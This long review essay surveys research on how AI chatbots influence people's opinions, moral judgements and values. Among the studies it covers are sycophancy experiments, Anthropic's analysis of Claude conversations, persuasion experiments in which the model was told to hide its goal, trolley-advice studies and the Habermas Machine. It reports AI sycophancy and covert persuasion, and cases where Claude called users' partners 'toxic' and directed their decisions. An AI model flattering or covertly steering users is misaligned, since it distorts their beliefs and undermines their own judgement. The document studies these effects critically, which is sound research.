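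Sometimes the user is right in the quarrel, and becoming more certain is then no mistake. But the chatbot has heard only one side, and if it would have agreed with almost any account, its agreement gives the user little reason for confidence. Someone who is more certain will probably also hold their view longer and yield less to objections. Sycophancy could therefore help a view pass tests of whether it lasts and withstands opposing arguments, even though the person has considered no new reasons.

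There is less sign that agreement makes opinions more extreme. Frantzi and colleagues had another AI model classify conversations as sycophantic if GPT-4o reinforced the user's opinion and avoided any real challenge to it. 98% of the conversations with no assigned stance were sycophantic. Yet the paper's regression suggests that talking to the model brought opinions slightly closer together, whereas pushing people further towards the view they already held should have moved those who disagreed further apart. Two people who started 5 points apart would, on average, end up 5.1 points apart in the control group and 4.5 points apart after talking to the model. This happened because people who initially disagreed with the model's leaning moved the most.

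Frantzi and colleagues also found no link between sycophancy and how much a person's opinion changed, but this was a weak test. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic, and the margin of error was around half a point, larger than the whole opinion shift among people whose model had no assigned stance. Participants did find sycophantic conversations more pleasant, and had a stronger impression that the AI was persuasive and shared their views. But their impressions did not reliably reflect the model's influence, since they found it about equally persuasive whichever stance it had, although their opinion shifts differed a good deal between stances.

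Assistants can also agree with users in ways that are hard to notice. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans used their own accounts to ask ChatGPT the same election questions just before the 2026 midterms. They asked with the memory feature on, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, and again with it off. Memory moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. ChatGPT recommended a vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

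These results are preliminary, and the slant is tiny, about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The project measured what ChatGPT wrote, not whether it changed anyone's opinion. But as with the biased autocomplete, someone who saw only the personalised answer could not notice what it left out.

### Records of real conversations

Usage records have one advantage over all these experiments because people chose to have the conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where both lead authors worked. Software sorted and summarised the conversations so that nobody had to look at users' messages without permission.

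The researchers wanted to know how often an AI could lead people to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. In one of the paper's examples, a person talks to an AI about a plan to clear a forest they know is ecologically important. During the conversation they come under pressure, without realising it, to accept that economic needs should come first. They still have the facts right, but their judgement no longer reflects what matters to them.

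It is rarely possible to tell someone's values from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues measured only the potential for distortion. For value judgements, they looked for users who handed moral questions over to the AI. Users can do this without having their judgement distorted. A woman who asks whether her brother treated her unfairly, and accepts the answer, has delegated a moral judgement, but she might have reached the same answer by her own standards. Sharma and colleagues note that deferring to someone else is not always harmful. The measure could also miss the person in the forest example entirely, because that person may never ask for a moral verdict.

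The most common severe risk was of false beliefs about reality, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. A severe risk of distorted value judgements was rarer. Even so, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 10,000 cases on a service with 100 million conversations. The risks were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where people often want help with a personal decision.

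In some of these conversations, Claude called a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without first helping them work out what they valued. Other users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and seemed to send them word for word. A few came back with regrets, saying things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition. These regrets are direct evidence that, on reflection, those users did not endorse the AI's influence on them. But the records contain only the regrets that people typed into a chat, so they cannot show how many others felt the same way or were still happy with what they had done.

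Among users who chose to give feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of risk. A rating given in the moment may reflect relief at having a clear answer, before the person has acted on it or had second thoughts. Many people may also sincerely want someone else to decide, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

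Developers often use such ratings in training, so models could learn to encourage more deference. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with the greater risk of distortion. In the feedback data, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers do not know why, but the models, the people who leave feedback, or their trust in AI may have changed.

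These records cannot show what users would otherwise have thought, because there is no comparison group and often no sign of what a person believed beforehand. A man who ends a conversation convinced that his partner is selfish may have been just as convinced when he began. Even if the transcript shows him changing his mind, a talk with a friend or a night's sleep might have had the same effect. For privacy reasons, the researchers could analyse only single conversations, so they could not see whether users later reconsidered.

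### Unwanted arguments and requested help

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into a debate. Others had reached a similar view before these results came out. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for the missing effects in politics. Some campaigns in the 2026 midterms had chatbots text voters, and one campaign reported that only 1.7% of those it contacted replied. Suppose that everyone who replied moved 10 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as opposing voters did in the Canadian and Polish experiments. The average shift among all the voters contacted would be

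0.017 × 10 = 0.17 points

The actual figure may well be lower, since many people who reply to a text soon lose interest. By this calculation, a method that works well in an experiment can achieve almost nothing in a campaign.

Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Political campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, who lost heavily. But nobody knows how they would have done without the advertisements, and this evidence concerns advertisements rather than conversations. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence campaigns that used its models. None of the five campaigns it described gained much of an audience, so we can learn little from them about how persuadable an audience would have been.

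The other interpretation of Kalla's results is that a chatbot's influence depends on whether the user has invited a discussion. The open conversation had a large effect on people who were recruited in the same way and were used to chatting with an AI, so they were not unusually resistant to persuasion. The difference was that they discussed the policy directly.

The lack of open persuasion probably doesn't explain why the hidden arguments were ineffective. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, an AI told only to inform people worked about as well as one told to persuade them. Those participants were paying attention to the answer, whereas someone who wants help with a spreadsheet has little reason to think about a stray remark on economic policy.

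People do raise such subjects themselves. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults, depending on the question's wording, had used AI for information about elections. Many others ask for practical advice, which can affect what they do. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly assigned some of them to talk with an AI assistant about inflation and their finances for up to five minutes. Most who did asked about their household budget, and the AI generally advised them to cut back.

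The advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but it left their understanding of economics and their explanations of inflation largely unchanged. Although it can be reasonable to follow sensible advice without learning the theory behind it, the change in spending is not a sign that these people had reached a considered view about inflation, because such a view would rest on beliefs that had barely changed.

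Each interpretation is probably right about a different situation. A campaign that wants to reach people who would rather not listen should expect results closer to Kalla's 0.034 than to 0.36. A person who asks an AI to help them think through a difficult question has already given it their attention, and often their reasons. In that respect, their situation is closer to the laboratory conversations than to eight weeks of unrelated requests.

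It still differs from most of those conversations, because the person has not asked for an advocate and the assistant may not favour either side. The voice study comes closest. It used ten-minute discussions with no instruction to persuade, and found a shift of 0.37 points. But the researchers chose the topic. Someone deciding whether to leave a marriage or a religion may have thought about it for years, which could make them harder to influence. They may also return to the same assistant every night for a month, which Kalla's experiment did not test.

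## What happens when people are told of the influence or argue back

People who discuss a hard question with an assistant might guard against its influence by learning what its instructions are or by arguing with it. Experiments on disclosure and counterargument are the closest researchers have come to testing reflective endorsement, because someone who knows where a view came from, or has raised objections to it, has begun to examine it.

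Researchers can warn people before a conversation to test whether expecting influence makes them change their views less, or debrief them afterwards to test whether they keep a new view once they know its source. Neither method shows what people would think after months of reflection.

### Warnings about a persuasive chatbot

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment, run the week before the requirement took effect, on whether telling users this reduces a chatbot's influence. The 1,500 British participants each rated one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, chatted with an OpenAI model, and rated the policy again. The researchers presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They instructed the model to argue for the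 policy with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. A third group saw the label and also read the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and the order to conceal its goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with the label and the instructions.

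The label added almost no new information, since at least 98% of each group knew they were talking to an AI. Reading the instructions reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). Part of this reduction could be a demand effect, because someone who has just read that a chatbot will try to persuade them may not want to admit that it succeeded. The reduction was about d = 0.25, only slightly above the 0.20 that Woodley and colleagues thought a demand effect could produce alone.

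People who had read the instructions also reported arguing against the chatbot more, and they wrote slightly more messages (3.4 on average, compared with 3.0 in the group with no notice). This suggests that they resisted by engaging with the arguments. But the researchers asked about arguing only after the final rating, so people who saw that their opinion had barely changed may have inferred that they had argued back.

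*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports two experiments that used a much vaguer warning. The warning explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side. The 3,208 American participants then talked to a model about housing policy or another political topic. The model argued against each person's initial view, unless that view was near the middle of the scale.

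The warning reduced the change in views by 48% on average (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). When the researchers combined the results in points, the reduction was 2.1, only a quarter of the average 8.4-point change among people who weren't warned. The two calculations weight the topics differently, so the 48% is a rough figure. It could also be too low, because regression to the mean would have moved many ratings in the direction the model was arguing, and a warning cannot reduce that part of the change.

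In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the model would take. This made no detectable difference, perhaps because the model's side soon becomes obvious in a conversation.

People who read the warning may have shifted less because they examined the arguments more carefully or because they discounted everything the model wrote, so the smaller shift does not show that their views were better considered. In the housing experiment, the researchers randomly assigned the model to use facts or emotional appeals. More careful thought should have weakened the emotional appeals most, but the warning's effect did not vary significantly across strategies and topics. This slightly favours the second explanation, although moderate differences could have gone undetected. People's trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly, so any discounting probably applied mainly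 to that conversation.

Warnings may have less effect when a conversation is about facts. In the conspiracy experiments, belief fell almost as much when people knew that the AI would try to change their minds as when they didn't, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that knowing this halved the effect. If warnings do matter less in such conversations, a likely reason is that people can't easily dismiss specific evidence against a claim just because its source wants to persuade them.

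Disclosing instructions also doesn't help when a model leans to one side because of its training, since there are no instructions to disclose. A dishonest campaign could misdescribe what it told its chatbot to do.

### Why warnings about autocomplete did not help

In the autocomplete experiments, neither a warning nor a debriefing reduced the shift in attitudes. The wording of the warnings is probably not the main reason, since even a vague warning worked with chatbots. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest reduction, but it is less likely that the experiments missed a reduction of half.

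A more plausible explanation is that people recognise influence more easily in a conversation than in autocomplete suggestions. A chatbot arguing for a policy is visibly taking a side, so someone who has read a warning can treat each message as advocacy. Most people who used the biased autocomplete thought its suggestions were balanced, so even after a warning they had nothing definite to resist.

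Authorship could matter too, because people may find it easier to discount what a chatbot wrote than an argument that is partly in their own words. They may remember adding an example about a friend but forget that a suggestion prompted it. People can also readily object in a conversation, while a writer who dislikes a suggestion usually ignores it and keeps writing.

These explanations remain untested. Researchers could test them by giving the same warning about the same topic to people who chat with an AI and people who write with one. They could also debrief people after a one-sided conversation about policy, then measure their opinions again without offering counterarguments. The closest existing evidence comes from the correction that followed the case for a conspiracy theory, but that correction combined a notice with a detailed rebuttal.

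### Arguing with an AI

Knowing that a partner is an AI may even lower people's resistance. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person and others that they were talking to an AI. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies, which argued against the participant's initial position.

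Participants who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, gave fewer reasons for their own position and used words like "but" and "however" less often. They were also persuaded more. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little chance of doing so with an AI. In pilot studies, many participants said that AI cannot hold a real opinion or that its opinion is fixed.

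Further experiments support this explanation. Participants argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank, when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded or gave them the goal of persuading their partner. The advantage disappeared when participants received a single message that they could not reply to. This result also counts against the idea that the advantage comes from people trusting an AI's knowledge more, since that trust should have made the single message more persuasive too.

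Other evidence is mixed. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* describes a study of debates with GPT-4, in which people who thought their opponent was an AI shifted their opinions more. But that belief was not randomly assigned, so people may have guessed that an unusually convincing opponent was an AI. Boissin and colleagues found that conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human. Those participants had set out their evidence beforehand, so they had rehearsed their reasons whether or not they argued later. The experiment with AI labels cannot resolve this, because nearly everyone in it knew the chatbot was an AI.

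People can also argue back without reflecting. According to Tomaino, arguing back makes people more resistant because they come up with reasons for the position they already hold. Someone who thinks of five advantages of morning exercise has searched only one side of the question, much as people do when they write with a biased assistant. A person who argues less may be giving the other side a fairer hearing. Counting disagreements doesn't show whether a person's objections were good or whether the AI answered them, so a better test would examine both.

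Whether a user's view survives an argument with an AI also depends partly on how readily the model gives in. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group employees tried to check a language model's suggestions for a business case. The harder they challenged the model, the harder it defended its original answer. A user may then give way because they have run out of replies. A sycophantic model might instead concede to a poor objection.

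### Defending an altered answer

People will also argue for positions they never took. In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly change participants' answers, show them the altered versions and ask them to explain their choices. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) used this method in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* to test whether the resulting changes in opinion would last.

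The researchers recruited 150 people on a Swedish university campus and included 140 in the analysis. Participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as returning control of schools from local councils to the state. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with each participant. The software had moved two of them across the middle of the scale, so someone who had opposed a proposal now saw a mark in favour. Half the participants only had to read out and confirm each position, while the others also had to explain it. Anyone who noticed a wrong answer could change it. Participants rated the proposals again a few minutes later and after about a week. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people.

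Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. They were more likely to correct an altered answer when their original opinion was strong and they felt confident about it. After a week, 41% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were on the opposite side of the scale from the original answer, compared with 12% and 17% of answers the software had not altered. The experimenters had offered no arguments for the new positions, so any reasons participants gave were their own.

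These percentages exaggerate the average effect, because people tended to correct the altered answers they cared about and leave the others uncorrected. The software chose at random which answers to alter, so a fairer comparison includes every altered answer, corrected or not. On this measure, the alteration moved ratings by 12 to 13 points on a 100-point scale shortly afterwards. After a week, the effect was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

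Strandberg and colleagues also argue that explaining an altered answer made people's views shift more. Among accepted answers, the shift after a week was around 20 points for people who had given reasons and 10 for those who had only confirmed their position. But people who had to give reasons corrected somewhat more of the altered answers, so the ones they accepted may have concerned opinions they held less firmly. Across all altered answers, accepted or corrected, explaining made no significant difference in either experiment. Among accepted answers, longer explanations were not associated with larger shifts.

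The experiments show that a sincere defence is weak evidence that someone reached a view by their own reasoning. A participant could explain why the state should run schools a few minutes after marking the opposite answer. The reasons might still be good, even though they came after the answer and did not produce it.

This result doesn't show that the participants were irrational either, as Strandberg and colleagues point out. A person who saw the altered answer had to reconcile their memory of what they thought with what looked like a record of it. In everyday life, most people would be right to trust such a record.

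Deception may not be necessary to change people's views. According to the summary of a project funded by Fundação Bial, a Portuguese foundation, researchers used a version of choice blindness to try to change harmful personal beliefs, and found no large difference in results between the usual method and a version without deception. They suggest that people's views can change because they believe an answer is their own, and also because they explain it, whoever it came from. If so, a debriefing would correct the false belief about the answer's source but leave the effect of having explained it, which could help explain why debriefing failed in the autocomplete experiment. Strandberg and colleagues debriefed participants only after the last rating, so their results do not show whether people would have kept the new opinions once they knew about the trick.

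### Good reasons and forgotten opinions

A debriefing works only if people can judge how far the influence moved them, which requires remembering what they thought before. Such memories are unreliable. Strandberg and colleagues cite research in which people whose beliefs had changed remembered their old beliefs as closer to their new ones than they had been.

Suppose Anna and Ben both opposed new flats in their neighbourhood, and both support them after talking to a chatbot. They then learn that the chatbot had instructions to persuade them, and neither changes their mind. Anna remembers that she used to worry about rents, can say what evidence answered that worry, and has since looked for counterevidence. Ben thinks he was always more or less in favour, so the debriefing seems to him to have little to do with his opinion. They rate their support for the flats identically, and Ben may defend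 his view just as fluently, but only Anna has examined how her view changed.

Researchers could distinguish such cases by recording people's reasons as well as their ratings before the conversation. Later, they could ask people what they used to think and why they changed their minds, and only then show them their original answers. Someone like Anna could explain what was wrong with her old reasons.

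Ben's answer would be harder to interpret. He might have had a good reason to change his mind and forgotten it along with his old opinion. Showing him the record could also influence him, because people in the choice blindness experiments moved towards whatever they believed they had answered. If he went back to opposing the flats, he might be deferring to the record instead of reconsidering. To find out which view he endorses, researchers would have to show him both his old reasons and the chatbot's arguments and let him weigh them again.

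## Moral judgements and personal values

Most of the opinion shifts in these experiments could have happened without people's values changing. Someone who stops supporting a night-time curfew for teenagers may have learned that curfews don't reduce violence, or may have come to care more about teenagers' freedom. Either change could lower their rating of the policy by the same amount.

Moral dilemmas fix the facts, which seems to avoid this problem. If a runaway trolley is certain to kill five people unless someone sacrifices a sixth, no evidence about trolleys can settle what to do. But a person's judgement about one dilemma can change without a change in their general standards. Most people want to save lives and also think it wrong to kill, and someone who answers differently the second time may only have weighed those two standards differently that day.

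### Advice about a trolley

In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed one of these answers to Americans who had to judge a trolley dilemma, and attributed it to either ChatGPT or a moral advisor.

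In one version of the trolley problem, the only way to save five people is to push a stranger off a bridge. After ChatGPT advised pushing him, 63% of participants approved, compared with 25% after it advised against it. The true gap may be smaller. The researchers analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the advice and its source, and people who had ignored the advice may have been more likely to forget it.

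Most participants did not recognise the influence. When asked whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, 80% said yes. That figure alone does not prove them wrong, because a gap of 38 points could arise if only about one person in five changed their answer. Participants' guesses about how they would have answered on their own are better evidence. For advice from ChatGPT, these guesses differed between the two groups about as much as the real answers did. Evidently, most of the people who admitted to being influenced were not the ones the advice had moved.

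People might have followed ChatGPT because it argued well. To test this, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, cut the argument from some of the answers and left only the recommendation. Among the 1,269 participants they analysed, these shares approved of pushing the stranger:

| Source and form of the advice | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
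|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

People followed advice as readily without an argument as with one, whoever seemed to be giving it. Krügel and colleagues conclude that advice gives people an easy way to avoid an unpleasant choice. Those who followed ChatGPT did find its advice more plausible when it came with an argument (4.3 compared with 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they seem mainly to have used the argument to justify a decision they would have made anyway. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, removing facts and arguments eliminated most of the effect. If people change a moral judgement just as readily without hearing a reason, the new judgement is probably not a considered one.

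However, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. The two findings are compatible because a bad argument gives people a reason to distrust its conclusion, while a bare recommendation gives them no argument to object to.

In two studies with 1,925 participants, Ikeda (2024, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced moral decisions about as much as an expert's. It did not affect every decision, and those based on negative emotions were particularly hard to change. People who were more afraid of being wrong followed both kinds of advice more, but trust in AI made no difference. This fits the idea that advice relieves people of a difficult choice.

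### Longer conversations about right and wrong

A recommendation can change a single judgement without changing the moral standard behind it. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tried to measure the standard itself. They set up one version of GPT-4o to reason from deontology, which judges acts by rules such as a ban on killing, and another to reason from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on overall well-being.

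Participants judged 20 dilemmas. In ten of them a harmful act brings about the better outcome, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten a similar act does too little good to justify the harm, so both theories reject it. A standard method turns the answers into two scores:

U = share of harms rejected when the theories agree − share rejected when they conflict

D = share rejected when the theories conflict ÷ (1 − U)

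Someone who rejects the harm in 90% of the dilemmas where utilitarianism and deontology agree and 60% of those where they conflict has a utilitarian score (U) of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and a deontological score (D) of 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.86. U measures how much good consequences change a person's answers, and D measures how often the person rejects harm when consequences do not determine the answer.

In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with their assigned model, averaging about two and a half exchanges, and then judged it again. Each model raised participants' scores for its own theory, and the two groups differed by d = 0.90 on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian one. When participants judged the dilemmas alone two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73, or about 60% and 75% of their original size.

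Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had internalised the principles. But participants saw the same 20 dilemmas every time and had discussed all of them with the model, so they may have remembered their decision on each one without adopting a general rule. New dilemmas at the follow-up would have tested this much better.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a control group who judged the dilemmas without AI. To test whether the change extended to other issues, participants then rated 11 policies they had not discussed, including mandatory vaccination, gun restrictions and the legalisation of euthanasia. The deontological model raised people's deontological score by 0.77 standard deviations compared with the control group. Lyu and colleagues estimate that this increase in turn reduced support for ten of the policies and the intention to vote for each of the 11.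 The utilitarian model raised people's utilitarian score by 0.67 standard deviations, but this had no such indirect effect on any policy.

These policy results are weaker evidence than they appear to be. The calculation multiplies how much the model raised the deontological score by how strongly that score was associated with opposition to a policy, and only the first number comes from random assignment. Religious people, for example, might both score higher and oppose abortion. The product could then be negative even if the model left average support for legal abortion unchanged.

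Another odd result is that a stronger commitment to moral rules went with less support for both gun restrictions and the death penalty. Lyu and colleagues suggest that this commitment makes people wary of actively endorsing anything that might do wrong, so they prefer the status quo. Alternatively, people who had just spent a long session with a model that kept advising against harmful acts may have been more inclined to answer no to the next questions. Dilemmas in which a rule requires someone to act, such as keeping a difficult promise, could distinguish between the two explanations.

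Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied more ordinary wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated how immoral such acts were on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their judgement, and had neutral conversations about four others. The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if the rating was below 5.

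Average ratings of the acts that the chatbot tried to excuse fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of those it tried to condemn rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Ratings in the neutral condition hardly changed.

Regression to the mean would produce much the same pattern, including ratings that had not returned to their starting level two weeks later. The neutral scenarios are a poor check because their ratings averaged about 5.5, near the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean, but comparing scenarios with similar starting ratings, or choosing the chatbot's side at random, would be more convincing. When they compared the two conditions directly, the difference after two weeks was only just significant (p = 0.043).

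Their evidence that participants were unaware of the influence is also indirect. People found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one, but they could have done so while knowing that it was trying to persuade them. Despite the title, the experiment measured judgements of particular acts rather than general moral standards. A person might judge the manager less harshly after hearing that the relative could improve with training, and still disapprove of favouritism as much as before. A real change in moral standards might also be expected to change how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer, but those ratings did not change consistently.

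### Measuring values themselves

Psychologists have tools for measuring general values. The best known come from Shalom Schwartz, who defined values as "trans-situational goals" that guide a person's life. One version of his questionnaire has 57 items covering 19 values, such as tradition and self-direction. Another family of questionnaires measures how much weight people give to moral foundations such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. If a person's answers to such a questionnaire change after months of using an AI, new beliefs about a particular policy are unlikely to be the reason.

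Five searches of a preprint archive, the medical database PubMed and the wider web found no study that gave people a value inventory or a moral foundations questionnaire before and after they used AI, and no panel study that followed AI users' values over time. This small number of searches could easily have missed something, but such studies are evidently rare.

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested how well an AI could infer people's values, but not whether a month of chatting with a chatbot changed those values. Twenty people texted the chatbot, and an AI then used the conversations to predict their answers to Schwartz's questionnaire. Its predictions matched their own answers moderately well, though they were too high for self-direction and too low for tradition.

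In a later interview, the participants looked at the AI's account of their values, and 13 of the 20 ended up convinced that AI can understand human values. Some praised it as a "third-person mirror". Such an account could influence people's views, since people in the choice blindness experiments moved towards the answers they believed they had given. Someone who trusts the account may start to see themselves as more independent and less traditional than they are.

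The five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues had a design much better suited to the question. They randomly assigned 992 people to personalised or ordinary chatbots, and each person spent 15 to 20 minutes a day getting advice on subjects such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. But they set out to study closeness to the AI, reliance on it and willingness to confide in it. To test whether chatbot use changed people's values, they would also have needed a group without a chatbot and a value questionnaire at the start and end, which would have added a few minutes.

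An existing Dutch panel, LISS, may provide suitable long-term data. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* (Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues, 2025) shows that researchers can use the panel's existing questions to measure eight of Schwartz's ten basic values. Adding questions about AI use would let them compare people who take it up with people who don't. These groups would differ in other ways too. For example, people who are becoming less traditional may also be quicker to try a chatbot. Giving randomly chosen panel members free chatbot access for a year would address this problem.

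An inventory can still miss a change in values, because two people who both rate honesty as very important may mean different things by it, and what one person means by it may change over time.

### A machine for finding agreement

Some systems are meant to help people state or reconcile their views, not to persuade them. The best-known is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

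Members of a small group each write a short opinion in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts 16 possible group statements, another predicts how each member would rank them, and the software picks the winner of a simulated election. The system repeats this to produce several statements, which the members rank. They then write criticisms of the favourite, and the AI revises it. In 56% of comparisons, participants preferred the AI's first statements to those of human mediators whom the researchers had trained and paid.

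Participants also rated their own position before and after the session. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares on each side, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60. On average this rose by about eight points. In a group of five where everyone takes a side, one person who crosses from the minority to the majority changes a 3–2 split into 4–1 and raises the score from 20 to 60. The average rise is therefore equivalent to

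8 ÷ 40 = 0.2

such switches per discussion, or one person in 25. More people reported smaller movements. In 30% of discussions participants said that their view had moved closer to the group's, and in 60% that it had not changed.

The system may have either recorded existing agreement or helped to create it. In a comparison, 372 participants read and rated each other's opinions but saw no group statement, and their groups came no closer to agreement. These participants also wrote no criticisms, so the missing statement was not the only difference.

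An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in discussions where participants preferred the human mediator's statement. Privately giving an opinion to a mediator and then seeing a shared text may therefore matter more than whether a human or an AI drafts the text.

The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions, and on some questions opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The groups may all have responded to the same good arguments, or the AI may have leaned the same way in all of them.

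Tessler and colleagues measured how often the AI's statements fell on one side of the group's middle opinion. This measure of lean did not significantly predict which way people's views moved, but the estimate was positive, and the test could have missed a moderate influence. It would also miss a statement that took a middle position but mentioned only some of the relevant considerations, as the biased autocomplete did.

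Endorsement is not a good guide either, because the developers trained the system to produce statements that people would endorse. In two-thirds of discussions, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written. The statement may have put their existing view into better words, or it may have changed their view. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that seeking consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never made consensus the goal. Tessler and colleagues had already asked in their 2024 paper whether agreement is a desirable goal, and noted that people may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair discussion even if it does not fully match their view.

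AI can help people discuss politics without changing their positions. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in each divisive political conversation an assistant that suggested ways to word their messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both people became more willing to let opponents express their views in public, but neither changed their policy positions. The Habermas Machine differs from this assistant in that it proposes a position for people to share.

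#### Deliberation without AI

People also change their minds when they deliberate without AI. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators, question experts from opposing sides, and then answer the survey again. Their new views can more reasonably be called considered than views changed by ten minutes with an advocate, because participants have had time to think and have heard more than one side.

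However, human deliberation does not reliably bring people together. In the research on citizens' assemblies that Tessler and colleagues cite, discussion sometimes made opinions more alike and sometimes more polarised. No single figure for how far views move without AI can therefore be subtracted from the Habermas Machine's eight points. Tessler and colleagues' own assembly also left out the usual fact-finding and expert testimony, so it resembled only part of a full deliberation.

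To compare AI and human mediators directly, researchers would randomly assign groups to one or the other and give them all the same questions, briefing materials and time. They should also include two AI mediators with opposite slants. If groups reached similar conclusions under all the mediators, the AI would mostly be bringing out what people think when they deliberate, but if their conclusions followed the AI's slant, the AI would be partly determining them.

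### Interviews about what matters

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) distinguish values from means more directly. They define a value as a standard that someone uses in making choices and that is not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may look for one that is open and is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Being open is only a practical requirement, but intimacy is part of what the person cares about.

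A GPT-4 chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should respond to a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If someone answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what good thing the rule protected. It could also ask about a time when the person had lived by the value, or about someone they admired. It then wrote a "values card" listing what the person pays attention to when choosing. The person could edit the card until they were satisfied with it.

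Almost everyone (97%) got a card, including people who began with slogans like "Abortion is murder", and 89% felt that the process represented them well. People whose first answers sounded ideological were just as likely as others to say that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. Klingefjord and colleagues think this suggests that the interview elicits something more personal than slogans.

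The result could also mean that the chatbot restated people's beliefs in terms they found hard to reject. A person who thinks that killing is wrong whatever the consequences may regard that rule as the value itself, not as a way to protect something else. Repeatedly asking what good lies behind the rule presupposes that the rule is not itself the value. Many participants said the interview gave them a clearer idea of what was important to them, but one would expect them to say this whether it had uncovered their values or supplied them.

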